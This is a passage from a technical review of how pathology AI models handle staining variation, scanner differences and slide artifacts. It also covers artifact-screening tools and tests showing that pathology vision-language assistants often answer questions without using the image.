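Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, described in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*. The models they tested predict microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, a sign of the same DNA repair defect that MSIntuit screens for. They trained 300 attention-based aggregators on TCGA slides, 100 each using embeddings from UNI2-h, H-optimus-1 and Virchow2. The 100 models for each encoder differed in their random starting values, in how the slides were split between training and validation, and in which hospitals were left out. They also included six publicly available models built on two older encoders, for a total of 306.

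The protocol has three steps:

1. Select reference stains. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured dye intensities and color vectors in PLISM for 77 combinations of staining recipe and scanner. They chose the palest and the darkest combination, one in which the two dyes have very similar colors, and one in which the colors are more distinct.
2. Characterize the test slides. They used slides from 738 patients in SurGen, a public collection of colorectal cancers, and estimated each slide's dye intensities and color vectors from ten tiles.
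3. Simulate and compare. They recolored every tile to match each reference, ran all the models on the four recolored versions and the original, and compared the AUCs. For the pale and dark stains they changed only the intensities, and for the other two only the color vectors.

The measure of a model's stability was the gap between its highest and lowest AUC across the five versions of the slides. This gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. On the original slides, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, so the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of stain.

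| Simulated stain | Median change in AUC | Largest drop for any model | Models that did best on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | −0.005 | 0.045 | 30 |
| Dark | +0.001 | 0.044 | 127 |
| Dyes distinct in color | −0.001 | 0.032 | 51 |
| Dyes similar in color | −0.006 | 0.078 | 33 |

The other 65 models did best on the original slides. The typical change was tiny, but some models did much worse, and the best stain differed between models. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a darker stain will help just because it helped the largest group of models here.

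More accurate models were only slightly more stable. The correlation between a model's AUC on the original slides and its gap was −0.28, so differences in accuracy account for about 8% of the variation in the gap. The correlation was stronger among the UNI2-h models (−0.51) and not statistically significant among the H-optimus-1 models (−0.14).

The effect of staining matters when a hospital is choosing between models that look equally good. Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Their AUCs ranged from 0.902 to 0.911, too close to tell apart with 738 patients, but their gaps differed about twofold. The gap was 0.009 to 0.013 for the UNI2-h models in this group, and 0.020 to 0.024 for the two H-optimus-1 models and a public model built on CTransPath.

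Models using Virchow2 were less stable than those using UNI2-h or H-optimus-1, the opposite of what the robustness index suggests. The index reflects every difference between hospitals, so an encoder can do well on it and still be sensitive to stain color. Schoenpflug and colleagues were also surprised by how well the CTransPath model did, since they regard its encoder as one of the less robust ones. They suggest that training its aggregator on more than 13,000 patients from 16 cohorts made up for the encoder's weakness. That may be right, but CTransPath's predictions were also among the most consistent across scanners in CHIME, so the encoder may be more robust than its reputation suggests.

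These gaps probably understate the effect on patients. AUC does not detect uniform shifts in the scores, as Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge, and each simulation gives all 738 slides the same dye intensities or the same color vectors. In a hospital where staining varies from day to day, the variation could also change how patients rank against one another. Recoloring all slides to one target partly removes that problem.

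The simulated intensities also don't represent staining alone. In PLISM, hematoxylin intensity varied slightly more between scanners (standard deviation 0.56) than between staining recipes (0.47), so a pale image can come from the scanner as well as from the dye. The angle between the two color vectors varied about twice as much between recipes as between scanners.

### Tumors stained in many hospitals

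*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used real slides of 14 types of soft-tissue tumor, including sarcomas and benign growths that resemble them. The researchers trained classifiers on 835 slides stained and scanned at one London hospital. They then tested them on 280 more slides from the same laboratory and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions and scanned on the same make of machine. The seven models included TITAN and PRISM, which produce one embedding for a whole slide and learned from text as well as images. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

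| Model | Same laboratory | Many laboratories | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation (Google) | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| ResNet (no pathology pretraining) | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

The drop in overall accuracy was statistically significant for every model. UNI2, Virchow and TITAN were more robust than the ResNet, and the study calls their robustness "encouraging", but TITAN's error rate nearly doubled, from 6.8% to 13.1%, and UNI2's more than doubled. CONCHv1.5 lost over 17 percentage points of accuracy, although it was among the most stable encoders when Thiringer and colleagues changed only the scanner. The losses also varied by diagnosis. Accuracy held up for synovial sarcoma, for example, but was lowest for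 nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, which are both benign.

We can't attribute the whole drop to staining. The 813 slides came from different patients, and the hospitals that stained them probably differed in fixation and section thickness too. Some of the cases may also have been harder.

The researchers then added 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection to the training set and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy on the 813 slides rose significantly for UNI2, CONCHv1.5, Path Foundation and the ResNet, and results improved for the two benign tumors that had been classified worst. The change wasn't significant for TITAN, Virchow or PRISM, which had originally lost the least accuracy. On slides from the original laboratory, UNI2, CONCHv1.5 and Path Foundation became slightly less accurate.

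A gain from so few slides is worth knowing about, because many hospitals could collect 121 of them. But it doesn't show that the varied staining helped, since the extra slides also made the training set about 14% larger and came from the same archive as the test slides. Adding 121 slides from the original laboratory instead would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional cases alone.

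The study's scanner experiment was better controlled. The researchers took eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained in the London laboratory, and scanned every slide on an Aperio, a Hamamatsu and a 3D-Histech machine. They trained a separate classifier on each set of scans and tested all three on Aperio images. TITAN and UNI2 stayed accurate whichever scanner had supplied the training images, while Virchow, PRISM, CONCHv1.5 and the ResNet lost accuracy when the training images came from the Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech. Virchow had been one of the best models on slides from many laboratories, so resistance to one kind of variation doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

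None of the seven models generated text answers. For TITAN and PRISM, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the slide embedding, so the results reflect the information in that embedding, not the text a pathology assistant would generate.

### Restaining tissue from the same block

The same study also includes slides that come much closer to isolating the stain. The researchers cut 30 neighboring sections from one tumor of each of the 14 types and sent one section of every tumor to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining. They scanned the slides themselves on the same three machines. In two-dimensional maps of the UNI2 and TITAN embeddings, the slides grouped by diagnosis, with no visible grouping by laboratory. UNI2's embeddings also split by scanner within each diagnosis, but TITAN's hardly did.

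This evidence that staining matters little is weaker than it appears, because every slide with a given diagnosis came from the same tumor. The groups may therefore show only that the encoders recognize neighboring slices of one patient's tissue. The study also doesn't report how often the trained classifiers changed their diagnosis from one laboratory's section to the next, which would have been the most direct measure of staining's effect. The images are public, so other researchers could run that test.

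Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026), in *Staining normalization in histopathology*, used slides from more laboratories, 66 in 11 countries. Each laboratory had stained 3 µm sections of normal skin, kidney and colon from the same blocks by its usual methods, and one scanner digitized them all. The colors varied drastically, and many sections were clearly overstained or understained. When Khan and colleagues recolored the colon images in eight ways, the embeddings from UNI2 shifted substantially every time. Some of the methods also altered the tissue's appearance in other ways, so color may not explain all of the shift. All the tissue was healthy, so the slides showed no disease that a model could miss or misclassify.

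A smaller restaining experiment did test predictions, and the model failed on slides from a different batch. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, trained a network to predict from a lung tumor whether the cancer would spread to the brain, which pathologists can barely do better than chance. About eight months after the first batch of slides, the same laboratory cut and stained new sections from the same 154 patients' tissue, 10 to 20 µm from the originals. Networks had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.81 on new patients from the batch they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.53 on the other batch, which is little better than guessing. Recoloring the test images did not fix the problem.

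The stain can't have been a simple shortcut here, like the pink and purple slides of hospitals A and B, because the laboratory prepared slides from both groups of patients together in each batch. More likely, the network had learned subtle features whose appearance depends on how the laboratory prepared the slide. The network was also small. It was pretrained on everyday photographs and then retrained on slides from only 118 patients, all prepared within a day or so, which gave it little opportunity to learn which differences to ignore. The result is a warning about small, uniform training sets and is weaker evidence about large pathology encoders.

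### How realistic is a simulated stain?

Simulation can change one property of an image and leave the rest alone, so if a model's AUC falls when the dyes become more similar in color, the color change must be the cause. Software can also repeat the change on hundreds of patients' slides, which would take a lot of work in a laboratory.

However, the software multiplies all the hematoxylin on a slide by the same number, and real staining isn't that regular. Khan and colleagues describe real stain variation as highly non-linear and say that simulated colors still don't fully reproduce it. The method also works poorly on blood, dead tissue and heavy pigment, whose colors aren't mixtures of the two dyes. Schoenpflug and colleagues list other factors their simulation omits, including fixation time, section thickness, and the rinsing and drying steps of staining. Software could mimic the darkening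 in a thick section by increasing both dyes, but not the less distinct nuclear outlines that Shah and colleagues observed.

Software also cannot recover detail that the dye has hidden. In Lin and colleagues' darker batch, heavy staining obscured structures inside the nuclei that were easy to see in the paler batch, and lightening the images would not reveal them. A simulation that only recolors the image therefore probably underestimates the effect of a real change in a laboratory's staining.

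Physical restaining includes all of these effects, but other differences can affect the comparison. Two sections from the same block contain slightly different cells and may differ in thickness. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the new stain was applied to a new cut eight months later, and other things in the laboratory may have changed by then. Washing out the dye and restaining the same section would keep the cells the same. Ji and colleagues did this to replace H&E with an antibody stain, but they then had to realign the two images.

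### Why do accuracy tests look better than embedding tests?

The results for soft-tissue tumors seem more encouraging than those of de Jong and colleagues, but de Jong and colleagues compared distances between embeddings, while the tumor study first trained a classifier on the diagnoses. A classifier can learn to ignore a hospital signature that dominates the distances.

Training on slides from a single laboratory doesn't guarantee that the classifier will ignore the stain. In the earlier notation, another laboratory's stain adds a shift d to the embedding, which changes a linear classifier's score by w · d. If all the training slides have much the same stain, the shift never appears in the data, so training doesn't specifically penalize a large w · d. It may still be small, for instance if the encoder represents stain and tumor type in largely separate directions. When slides from other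 laboratories are added, any remaining sensitivity to stain causes errors during training, which pushes w · d toward zero. This could explain why a few outside slides helped UNI2 and CONCHv1.5 but made little difference to TITAN, Virchow and PRISM, which were already less sensitive.

Using a single training laboratory also made the test easier in one respect, because all the diagnoses shared the same stain and the classifier couldn't learn to use it as a shortcut.

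## What do blur, folds, bubbles and pen marks do, and can they be screened out?

Almost every slide has an artifact somewhere, but artifacts usually cover little of the tissue. Borrecho and colleagues ran GrandQC, the open-source artifact detector, on all 544 biopsy slides from one day's work at the Coimbra laboratory. It flagged at least one pixel on 97.1% of them, but the median slide had artifacts on 1.46% of its tissue. The mean was higher, at 4.7%, because a minority of slides were much worse. GrandQC flagged more than a tenth of the tissue on 12.3% of the slides.

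| Flagged as | Share of slides | Average share of tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Dark spot | 94.5% | 1.89% |
| Out of focus | 40.4% | 1.18% |
| Fold | 59.2% | 0.84% |
| Pen mark | 83.5% | 0.48% |
| Air bubble or slide edge | 59.0% | 0.30% |

All the pen-mark detections were false alarms. This laboratory scans its slides before a pathologist sees them, and a manual check found no pen marks on any of the 544 slides. Some detections were tissue edges burned during surgery, and others were the India ink used to mark the edge of a surgical specimen. Borrecho and colleagues didn't check the other artifact types slide by slide, so those rows also show what the software flagged and may include errors.

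Few of these faults bother a pathologist. Only one of the 544 slides needed rescanning, because the scanner had stitched its images together incorrectly. Many laboratories have more artifacts than this one, which ranked about sixth in a comparison of 20 pathology departments. Weng and colleagues estimated that artifacts affect 2% to 10% of slide area in TCGA.

The location of an artifact matters as much as its size. Losing 1.46% of the tissue will rarely change the diagnosis if a tumor fills half the slide, but a single fold could hide the whole tumor if a biopsy contains only one tiny one.

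### Artifacts pasted onto prostate tiles

Researchers usually measure the damage artifacts do by adding them to clean images with software and comparing a model's predictions before and after. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* did this in 2021 with a network that classified prostate tiles as tumor, benign glands or other benign tissue. The researchers made six sets of 120,000 tiles, each including 50,000 tumor tiles. They blurred every tile, or overlaid it with dust, a synthetic thread, stray skin-like cells or a drop of grease from a fingerprint.

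They scored the results with F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tumor tiles the network found, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of benign tiles it classified as tumor. The researchers had kept only tiles that the network classified correctly when clean, so F1 started at its maximum of 1.0.

Threads lowered F1 to 0.92. If all the errors were missed tumors, the model would have missed about 7,400 of the 50,000 tumor tiles, or 15%. Grease drops lowered F1 to just under 0.98. Rotating the tiles, a harmless change that hides nothing, lowered it to about the same level.

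Blur was more worrying because it caused errors at a level pathologists still found tolerable. At that level, the second of 16, the network missed 2,476 tumor tiles, or 4.95%. A scan that a pathologist considers sharp enough for diagnosis may therefore not be sharp enough for a model.

The researchers also mapped which parts of a tile most influenced the network's answer. Threads and dust mostly covered up evidence and did not add anything the network mistook for a tumor. With blur, the influential regions stayed roughly the same even when the answer changed from tumor to benign. Blur mostly changed the answer on tiles that were already hard to classify. The tumors the network missed were mainly ones with a single gland or less in the tile, or ones that closely resemble benign glands, and the false alarms were typically on inflamed or precancerous glands.

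These figures overstate the effect on an ordinary slide, where most tiles are undamaged. They also come from one older network that handled only one organ.

### Blur and low resolution in vision-language encoders

*Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares the vision-language encoders PathCLIP, PLIP and OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP. PathCLIP comes from the project that built the pathology assistant PathAsst, and was trained on more than 200,000 image-text pairs, many of them from research papers. Zheng and colleagues altered the images' brightness, contrast, sharpness, resolution, saturation and hue, and drew lines on them to imitate pen marks, applying each change at four levels of severity.

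One test was zero-shot classification from text descriptions. The lung tiles were either tumor or normal, and the bone tiles were living tumor, dead tumor or no tumor. The table shows PathCLIP's accuracy.

| Images | Lung | Bone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 69.7% |
| Blur, mildest | 52.4% | 63.5% |
| Blur, strongest | 21.8% | 59.5% |
| Resolution reduced by 20% | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Resolution reduced by 80% | 22.4% | 60.0% |
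| Drawn lines, fewest | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| Drawn lines, most | 43.5% | 56.3% |
| Saturation, four levels | 71.0–73.2% | 59.3–64.1% |

At the strongest blur, PathCLIP's accuracy on lung tissue was 21.8%, the same as the share of lung tiles that were normal (1,832 of 8,406). An encoder that called every tile normal would get this accuracy and the F1 score that Zheng and colleagues report. PathCLIP must therefore have matched nearly every blurred tile to the description of normal tissue and missed nearly every tumor.

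A slight change in contrast, a slight change in saturation, mild blur and a modest cut in resolution each lowered accuracy on the bone tiles from 69.7% to between 63% and 64%. Such different changes are unlikely to do the same amount of harm, so part of the drop probably comes from something all the altered images share, such as the way the software resized them. The fairer baseline for blur on lung tissue may then be about 72%, not 92%, though the fall to 21.8% is still drastic.

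Blur and low resolution did the most harm on lung tissue, but on bone, drawn lines and one of the hue changes were worse. Image size may explain the difference. The bone tiles were 1,024 pixels wide, and shrinking them to the encoder's 224 pixels discards most of the fine detail. If the software blurred the tiles before shrinking them, the blur mostly removed detail that would have been lost anyway.

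The other test, image retrieval, counted a search as correct only if the five closest images all belonged to the same class as the query. On lung tissue, PathCLIP's score fell from 94.8% to 74.4% under the strongest blur. Since 78% of the tiles were tumor, randomly chosen neighbors would score about 23%. The embeddings of blurred tiles evidently still contained a lot of information about the tissue, even though comparing them with text no longer worked.

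On the bone tiles, PathCLIP was the best of the three encoders at classification, with or without corruption, but PLIP was the best at retrieval. Zheng and colleagues suggest that sharper training images helped PLIP, since PathCLIP had learned from low-resolution figures in papers. A laboratory therefore can't use classification scores to choose an encoder for image search or to infer how an assistant would answer. Other researchers have tested assistants' answers directly with blurred images.

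Later tests of vision-language encoders haven't filled the gaps. In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025) assembled more than five million tiles from 26 organs, but their image tests covered only magnification, stain normalization and adversarial noise (pixel changes calculated to cause errors), not blur, folds or pen marks. They found that CONCH's balanced accuracy varied from 40% to 67% depending on how the class descriptions were worded, so PathCLIP's losses might also differ with other descriptions.

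### Eleven perturbations and twelve encoders

In the broadest recent test, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (July 2026) evaluated twelve pathology encoders and two ResNets on tiles from four public data sets. They froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier to recognize tumor, and applied eleven perturbations to the test images.

For each tile and each permitted strength, software searched for the version of the change that most harmed the model's prediction, rather than choosing one at random. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to ordinary laboratory conditions.

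To summarize them, Yajnik and colleagues defined the Perturbation Performance Index (PPI), which is the average AUC over equally spaced strengths:

PPI = (AUC₁ + AUC₂ + … + AUC_L) / L

L is the number of strengths in the chosen range. A model with AUCs of 0.98, 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.42 at five strengths has a PPI of 3.50/5, or 0.70. A model that classified perfectly at every strength would score 1.

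Noise, brightness changes and compression were the most damaging, with a PPI of about 0.4 to 0.6. Stain and color changes gave a PPI of about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zooming gave about 0.8 to 1.0. A PPI below 0.5 is possible because the search can make a model rank normal tissue above tumor.

This order depends partly on how the test was designed, so it shouldn't be used to decide which artifacts laboratories should worry about most. The researchers chose the maximum strength of both blur and noise. The search also has far more freedom with noise, which it can adjust pixel by pixel, than with blur, where it can change little besides the radius.

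Still, blur looks much less harmful here than it did for PathCLIP or the prostate network, probably in part because of the scoring. Like a change of scanner, blur can make every tile look more normal without changing the ranking. The AUC then stays high, but a model that uses a fixed threshold or picks the nearest description can miss most of the tumors. PathCLIP's results on lung tissue fit this pattern, because it classified nearly every tile as normal while its embeddings still grouped tiles by class. The linear classifiers had also trained on labeled examples of each task, unlike PathCLIP.

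Larger encoders were not consistently more robust. The correlation between an encoder's average PPI and its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) was only 0.15 to 0.55 across the data sets. The gains leveled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters. The encoders with more than a billion parameters (Prov-GigaPath and the two H-optimus models) did no better than medium-sized ones, and occasionally worse.

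EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 ranked highest. Phikon-v2's high rank is surprising because it came near the bottom in comparisons across hospitals or scanners. An encoder can apparently tolerate distortions of a single image well and still embed scans from different machines far apart.

### Folds, bubbles and pen marks are barely tested

None of these three stress tests included a fold or an air bubble. The 2021 researchers left out folds because they are hard to imitate, and pen marks because slides scanned before diagnosis don't have any. Zheng and colleagues included pen marks, but drew them with software.

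Labeled examples of real folds are also scarce. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes 400 artifact tiles from 16 annotated TCGA slides, of which 47% showed air bubbles, 29% pen marks, 18% blur and 5% (about 20 tiles) folds. GrandQC flagged folds on 59% of the Coimbra slides, so folds are common but few have been annotated.

The best evidence on real artifacts comes from Weng and colleagues, who ran two existing cancer detectors on regions of benign tissue that contained artifacts. The artifacts led to false tumor detections in 7 of 33 colorectal regions and about 18 of 105 lung regions. In another test, a fold led a cell-counting program to report tumor cells that weren't there. Weng and colleagues chose the regions because they contained artifacts, so these results are not error rates for whole slides. The programs were also built for specific cancers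 and did not use the general encoders that most newer models use.

### How a pen mark becomes a shortcut

Dust and bubbles land more or less at random, but pathologists put pen marks next to the tissue that matters. Lucassen and colleagues (2024), in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, warn that a model trained on marked slides may therefore learn to associate ink with tumors. Maleki, Afshari and colleagues (2020), in *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning*, report that about 12% of the slides in TCGA, a research collection, have such marks.

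Suppose an archive has 100 slides with cancer and 100 without, and pathologists drew on 60 of the cancer slides and 5 of the others. A rule that labels every slide with ink as cancerous would detect 60 of the 100 cancers with only 5 false positives, giving an AUC of 0.775. At a hospital that scans its slides before anyone draws on them, the same rule would detect no cancers and have an AUC of 0.5.

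Preserved-site cross-validation would not reliably expose this shortcut, because pathologists in many hospitals circle tumors in ink. A model that relies on ink could still score well at a new hospital if that hospital's archive also contained marked slides. A better test is to remove the ink, or exclude the marked areas, and see whether accuracy falls.

*Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, a study of nerve tumors, describes training images of hybrid tumors that still contained pen marks because the software had not cropped them out completely. The schwannomas, usually smaller, had unusually many tiles with jagged edges and empty background. The test slides had different faults, including blur. The researchers attribute the weaker test results to this mismatch, but they report no comparison with and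 without the pen marks, so the ink's contribution is unknown.

Ink doesn't always push a model toward a diagnosis of cancer. When the lung tiles had the most lines drawn on them, PathCLIP misclassified 56.5% of them, though only 21.8% of the tiles were normal. Even if it got every normal tile wrong, it must have called at least 44% of the tumor tiles normal. PathCLIP evidently hadn't learned to associate ink with tumor, or the association was too weak to outweigh the damage from the lines.

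### Measuring blur with one number

Screening means finding damaged areas before a model analyzes the slide and leaving them out. The simplest kind looks only for blur. In a sharp image, neighboring pixels can differ abruptly, and in a blurred one they change gradually. The Laplacian measures this at each pixel:

Laplacian = left + right + above + below − 4 × center

The result is zero in an evenly colored area and far from zero at a sharp edge, positive on one side and negative on the other. The software calculates it for every pixel in the tile and takes the variance, and a low variance suggests blur.

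A single row of pixels shows the effect if we compute left + right − 2 × center at each pixel. For the sharp edge 100, 100, 200, 200, the two middle pixels give 100 and −100. If blur spreads the edge to 100, 100, 125, 150, 175, 200, 200, the only nonzero results are 25 and −25. Variance depends on the squares of these results, so the blurred edge contributes a sixteenth as much as the sharp one.

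The method is fast and needs no training, but it can't distinguish a blurred tile from a sharp one with little detail. Fat can score low even in perfect focus. A sharp-edged speck of dust can raise the score of a tile whose tissue is blurred.

The results of variance filtering also depend on the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues excluded tiles with a variance below 500 from their TCGA training images. But on some of their rescanned slides, the same filter removed quite different numbers of tiles depending on the scanner, so they did not use it in the scanner comparison.

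Part of such a difference can be real, because some scanners focus better than others. When Weng and colleagues ran the same slides through two common scanners, one produced significantly more out-of-focus tissue. But the filter can also treat two equally sharp scans differently. Suppose a tile scores 400 on one scanner, and a second scanner's software increases contrast by 20%. Every Laplacian value rises by 20%, so the variance rises by 44%, to 576. With a threshold of 500, the filter discards the first scan and keeps the second.

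A laboratory could set a separate threshold for each scanner, for example by scanning some slides on both and choosing values that remove the same tissue from each scan.

### Detectors that outline several artifacts

Neural networks can learn to recognize other artifacts as well as blur. GrandQC uses one network to find the tissue on a low-magnification view of the slide, and a second to label every pixel of that tissue as clean or as one of several types of artifact. Weng and colleagues trained the second network on 420 slides with hand-drawn outlines. They added artificial blur to some of the images because the edges of real out-of-focus areas are hard to draw.

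The main test required slides with many artifacts, so a technician in Wiener Neustadt, Austria, made them. The technician pulled on tissue until it folded, laid threads on it, placed coverslips badly to trap air, and put drops of glue on the glass to spoil the focus. The set also includes fingerprints, dust and pen marks, and has 318 slides from 80 cases and four organs. Because the artifacts are physically real, the test is more convincing than one with software imitations, although a deliberate fold may not look quite like an accidental one. The slides also all came from one department and were scanned with one model of scanner.

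GrandQC's outlines of clean tissue had a Dice score of 0.919 to 0.938, depending on the magnification. If A is the area the software marks as clean and B the area the human annotator marked, then

Dice = 2 × (area in both A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

A high score for clean tissue partly reflects how much of the tissue is clean. If 10% of a slide is damaged, a useless detector that labels the whole slide clean scores 2 × 90 / (100 + 90), or 0.947. If 30% is damaged, it still scores 0.82. The test slides presumably had more damage than ordinary ones, so GrandQC's scores do mean something, but we can't judge them without knowing how much damage there was.

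Scores for individual artifacts were lower, partly because GrandQC mixed them up. Of the area it detected that contained dark spots or foreign objects, it labeled 24.6% as bubbles or slide edges, because the technician's synthetic threads looked like the rims of bubbles. These errors don't matter for excluding damaged tissue, but they do matter to a laboratory that wants to know which step of its slide preparation to fix.

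In *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small network for each of five faults: blur, folds, bubbles, damaged tissue and stray blood. They adjusted the threshold to miss as few faults as possible. On new data, the combined detector had a sensitivity of 97.93% and an F1 of 86.15%. If both figures describe the same decision between damaged and clean, about 23% of the tiles it flagged were clean.

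Pathology encoders may make hand-drawn training outlines unnecessary. Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, looked for tiles with unusual embeddings, grouped them into typical patterns, and used those patterns to recognize artifacts. On slides from one center, this method found blur, dark spots, slide edges and pen marks better than GrandQC and the 2025 detector *HistoART* did. It struggled with folds and blood. These results show that frozen embeddings contain information about many artifacts. This helps with screening, but a diagnostic model could also learn to use the artifacts as shortcuts.

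Small differences between artifact detectors' scores mean little at present. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that papers in this area rarely report how much their scores would vary with other test slides or another training run, so differences in the second decimal place can't be interpreted.

### What screening costs

Screening prevents some errors. When Weng and colleagues used GrandQC to exclude the artifacts from their benign lung and colorectal regions, all the false tumor detections disappeared. They also blurred at least 30% of each of 247 tumor regions and found that screening improved the cancer programs' results. That second test was easy for GrandQC because it had been trained on the same kind of artificial blur.

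Excluding a damaged area removes everything in it, including any tumor. If a diagnostic program then reports no cancer, the result applies only to the remaining tissue. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that GrandQC doesn't help such a program find anything in masked areas. They suggest that software should prompt a pathologist to look again when the masked area is large.

Mistaken exclusions can be worse than random losses because they can remove the diseased tissue. Early versions of GrandQC labeled the dark pigment of melanomas as air bubbles. Weng and colleagues added pigmented melanomas to the training set, but the error can still occur in heavily pigmented eye tumors, for which they recommend ignoring the bubble category. The false pen marks at Coimbra pose a similar problem for prostate and bladder tissue removed with a heated instrument, which often has burned edges.

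GrandQC also misses some faults, especially very small folds. Weng and colleagues think these folds are too small to affect later analysis. That is probably true for a program that outlines large tumors, but a program that classifies single cells could be more sensitive to them.

Some tissue is lost before artifact detection begins. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) found that the hand-drawn tissue outlines in one public data set leave out blurred tissue by definition. Software that searches for artifacts only inside such outlines will report almost no blur, and the blurred tissue will be missing from the analysis without being counted as excluded.

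GrandQC requires a modest amount of computing. On a powerful laptop, it took a median of 24 seconds per Coimbra slide and 8 hours 39 minutes for the day's 544 slides, somewhat longer than the 7 hours 10 minutes of scanning. A laboratory could run it overnight, but pathologists who start work as soon as the scans arrive would need a faster computer or several running in parallel.

Repairing the slide, when possible, is better than excluding tissue. Technicians can wipe off ink and dust, and a second scan can correct a focus error. A fold usually requires a new section, and a small biopsy may not have enough tissue left to cut one.

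## Do pathology assistants notice when the image is degraded?

A pathologist who gets a blurred scan can ask for another. An AI pathology assistant answers in words, so it could also say that an image is too poor to read, or at least state lower confidence, but there is little evidence that assistants do either. Some answer many questions correctly with no usable image, so damage to the image may barely affect their scores.

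### Taking the image away

Most of the evidence comes from *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, from July 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on questions about tissue images, then built a stricter set of questions called PathBind. They kept the wording of each question and changed the image in four ways:

- They blurred it in steps, which removes the finest detail first.
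- They removed it, so that the model received only the question and the possible answers.
- They replaced it with a blank image.
- They replaced it with the image from another question.

All 18 models answered five public question sets without the images. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without them, and GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% with images and 46.9% without them. Guessing would give 32.2%.

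The blur and replacement experiments used the small test set of PathMMU, a collection of more than 33,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for four models with medical or pathology training and the general models they were built from. The wrong images came from either the same part of the test set as the question or a different part. Guessing would answer 23.4% of the questions correctly.

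| Model | Right image | No image | Blank image | Wrong image, same part | Wrong image, other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patho-R1 | 63.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (its base) | 51.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.6% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (its base) | 36.3% | 32.1% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 57.5% | 45.7% | 41.5% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
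| Qwen2-VL (its base) | 48.6% | 35.1% | 9.0% | 34.2% | 36.6% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.0% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (its base) | 37.0% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 33.1% | 32.6% |

Patho-R1 still scored about twice what guessing would give when it was shown a blank image. PathGen-LLaVA averaged 55.0% across the three kinds of replacement image, only 7.6 points below its score with the right image.

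Suppose the question is "Which feature in this image supports the diagnosis of papillary thyroid carcinoma?" and the options are nuclear grooves, keratin pearls, Auer rods and Reed-Sternberg cells. Anyone who has read a pathology textbook can choose nuclear grooves without looking at the image, and so can a language model trained on pathology text.

### Splitting a score into text and image

Zhang and colleagues call the difference between a model's accuracy with and without the image its multimodal gain:

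Accuracy with the image = accuracy without it + multimodal gain

PathGen-LLaVA scored 62.6 on the small PathMMU test. Of that, 51.2 points, more than four-fifths, were available from the text alone, and the image added the other 11.4.

PathGen-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 51.2% with no image to 56.3% with an unrelated image from another part of the test set. So 5.1 of the 11.4 points gained with the correct image came from having any tissue image, and only 6.3 came from having the right one. A likely reason is that the model trained on questions paired with images, so a question without one is unfamiliar input.

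A model can use images and still gain little accuracy from them, because the gain is a net figure. If the image corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 9, the gain is 11 points, although the image changed at least 29 answers. The image can also support an answer that the text already suggests, which adds nothing to the gain.

### Why steady accuracy under blur can be a bad sign

Several models stayed fairly accurate under moderate or even strong blur. For an encoder with a classifier on top, we would call this robustness, because its predictions depend only on the image. An assistant also receives the question, so it may stay accurate partly by relying on the text. Without any information from the image, PathGen-LLaVA's accuracy would fall by only about 11 points and Quilt-LLaVA's by about 7.

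A fairer measure is how much of the multimodal gain survives:

Share of gain kept = (accuracy with the blurred image − accuracy without an image) / multimodal gain

Suppose two assistants both score 60% on sharp images and 55% on blurred ones. Without images, the first scores 50% and the second 25%. Sharp images therefore added 10 points to the first assistant's score and blurred images added 5, so blur removed half of what the images contributed. For the second, sharp images added 35 points and blurred images added 30, so it kept 86% of the gain. Only the second assistant is usefully robust to blur, even though both have the same scores with images.

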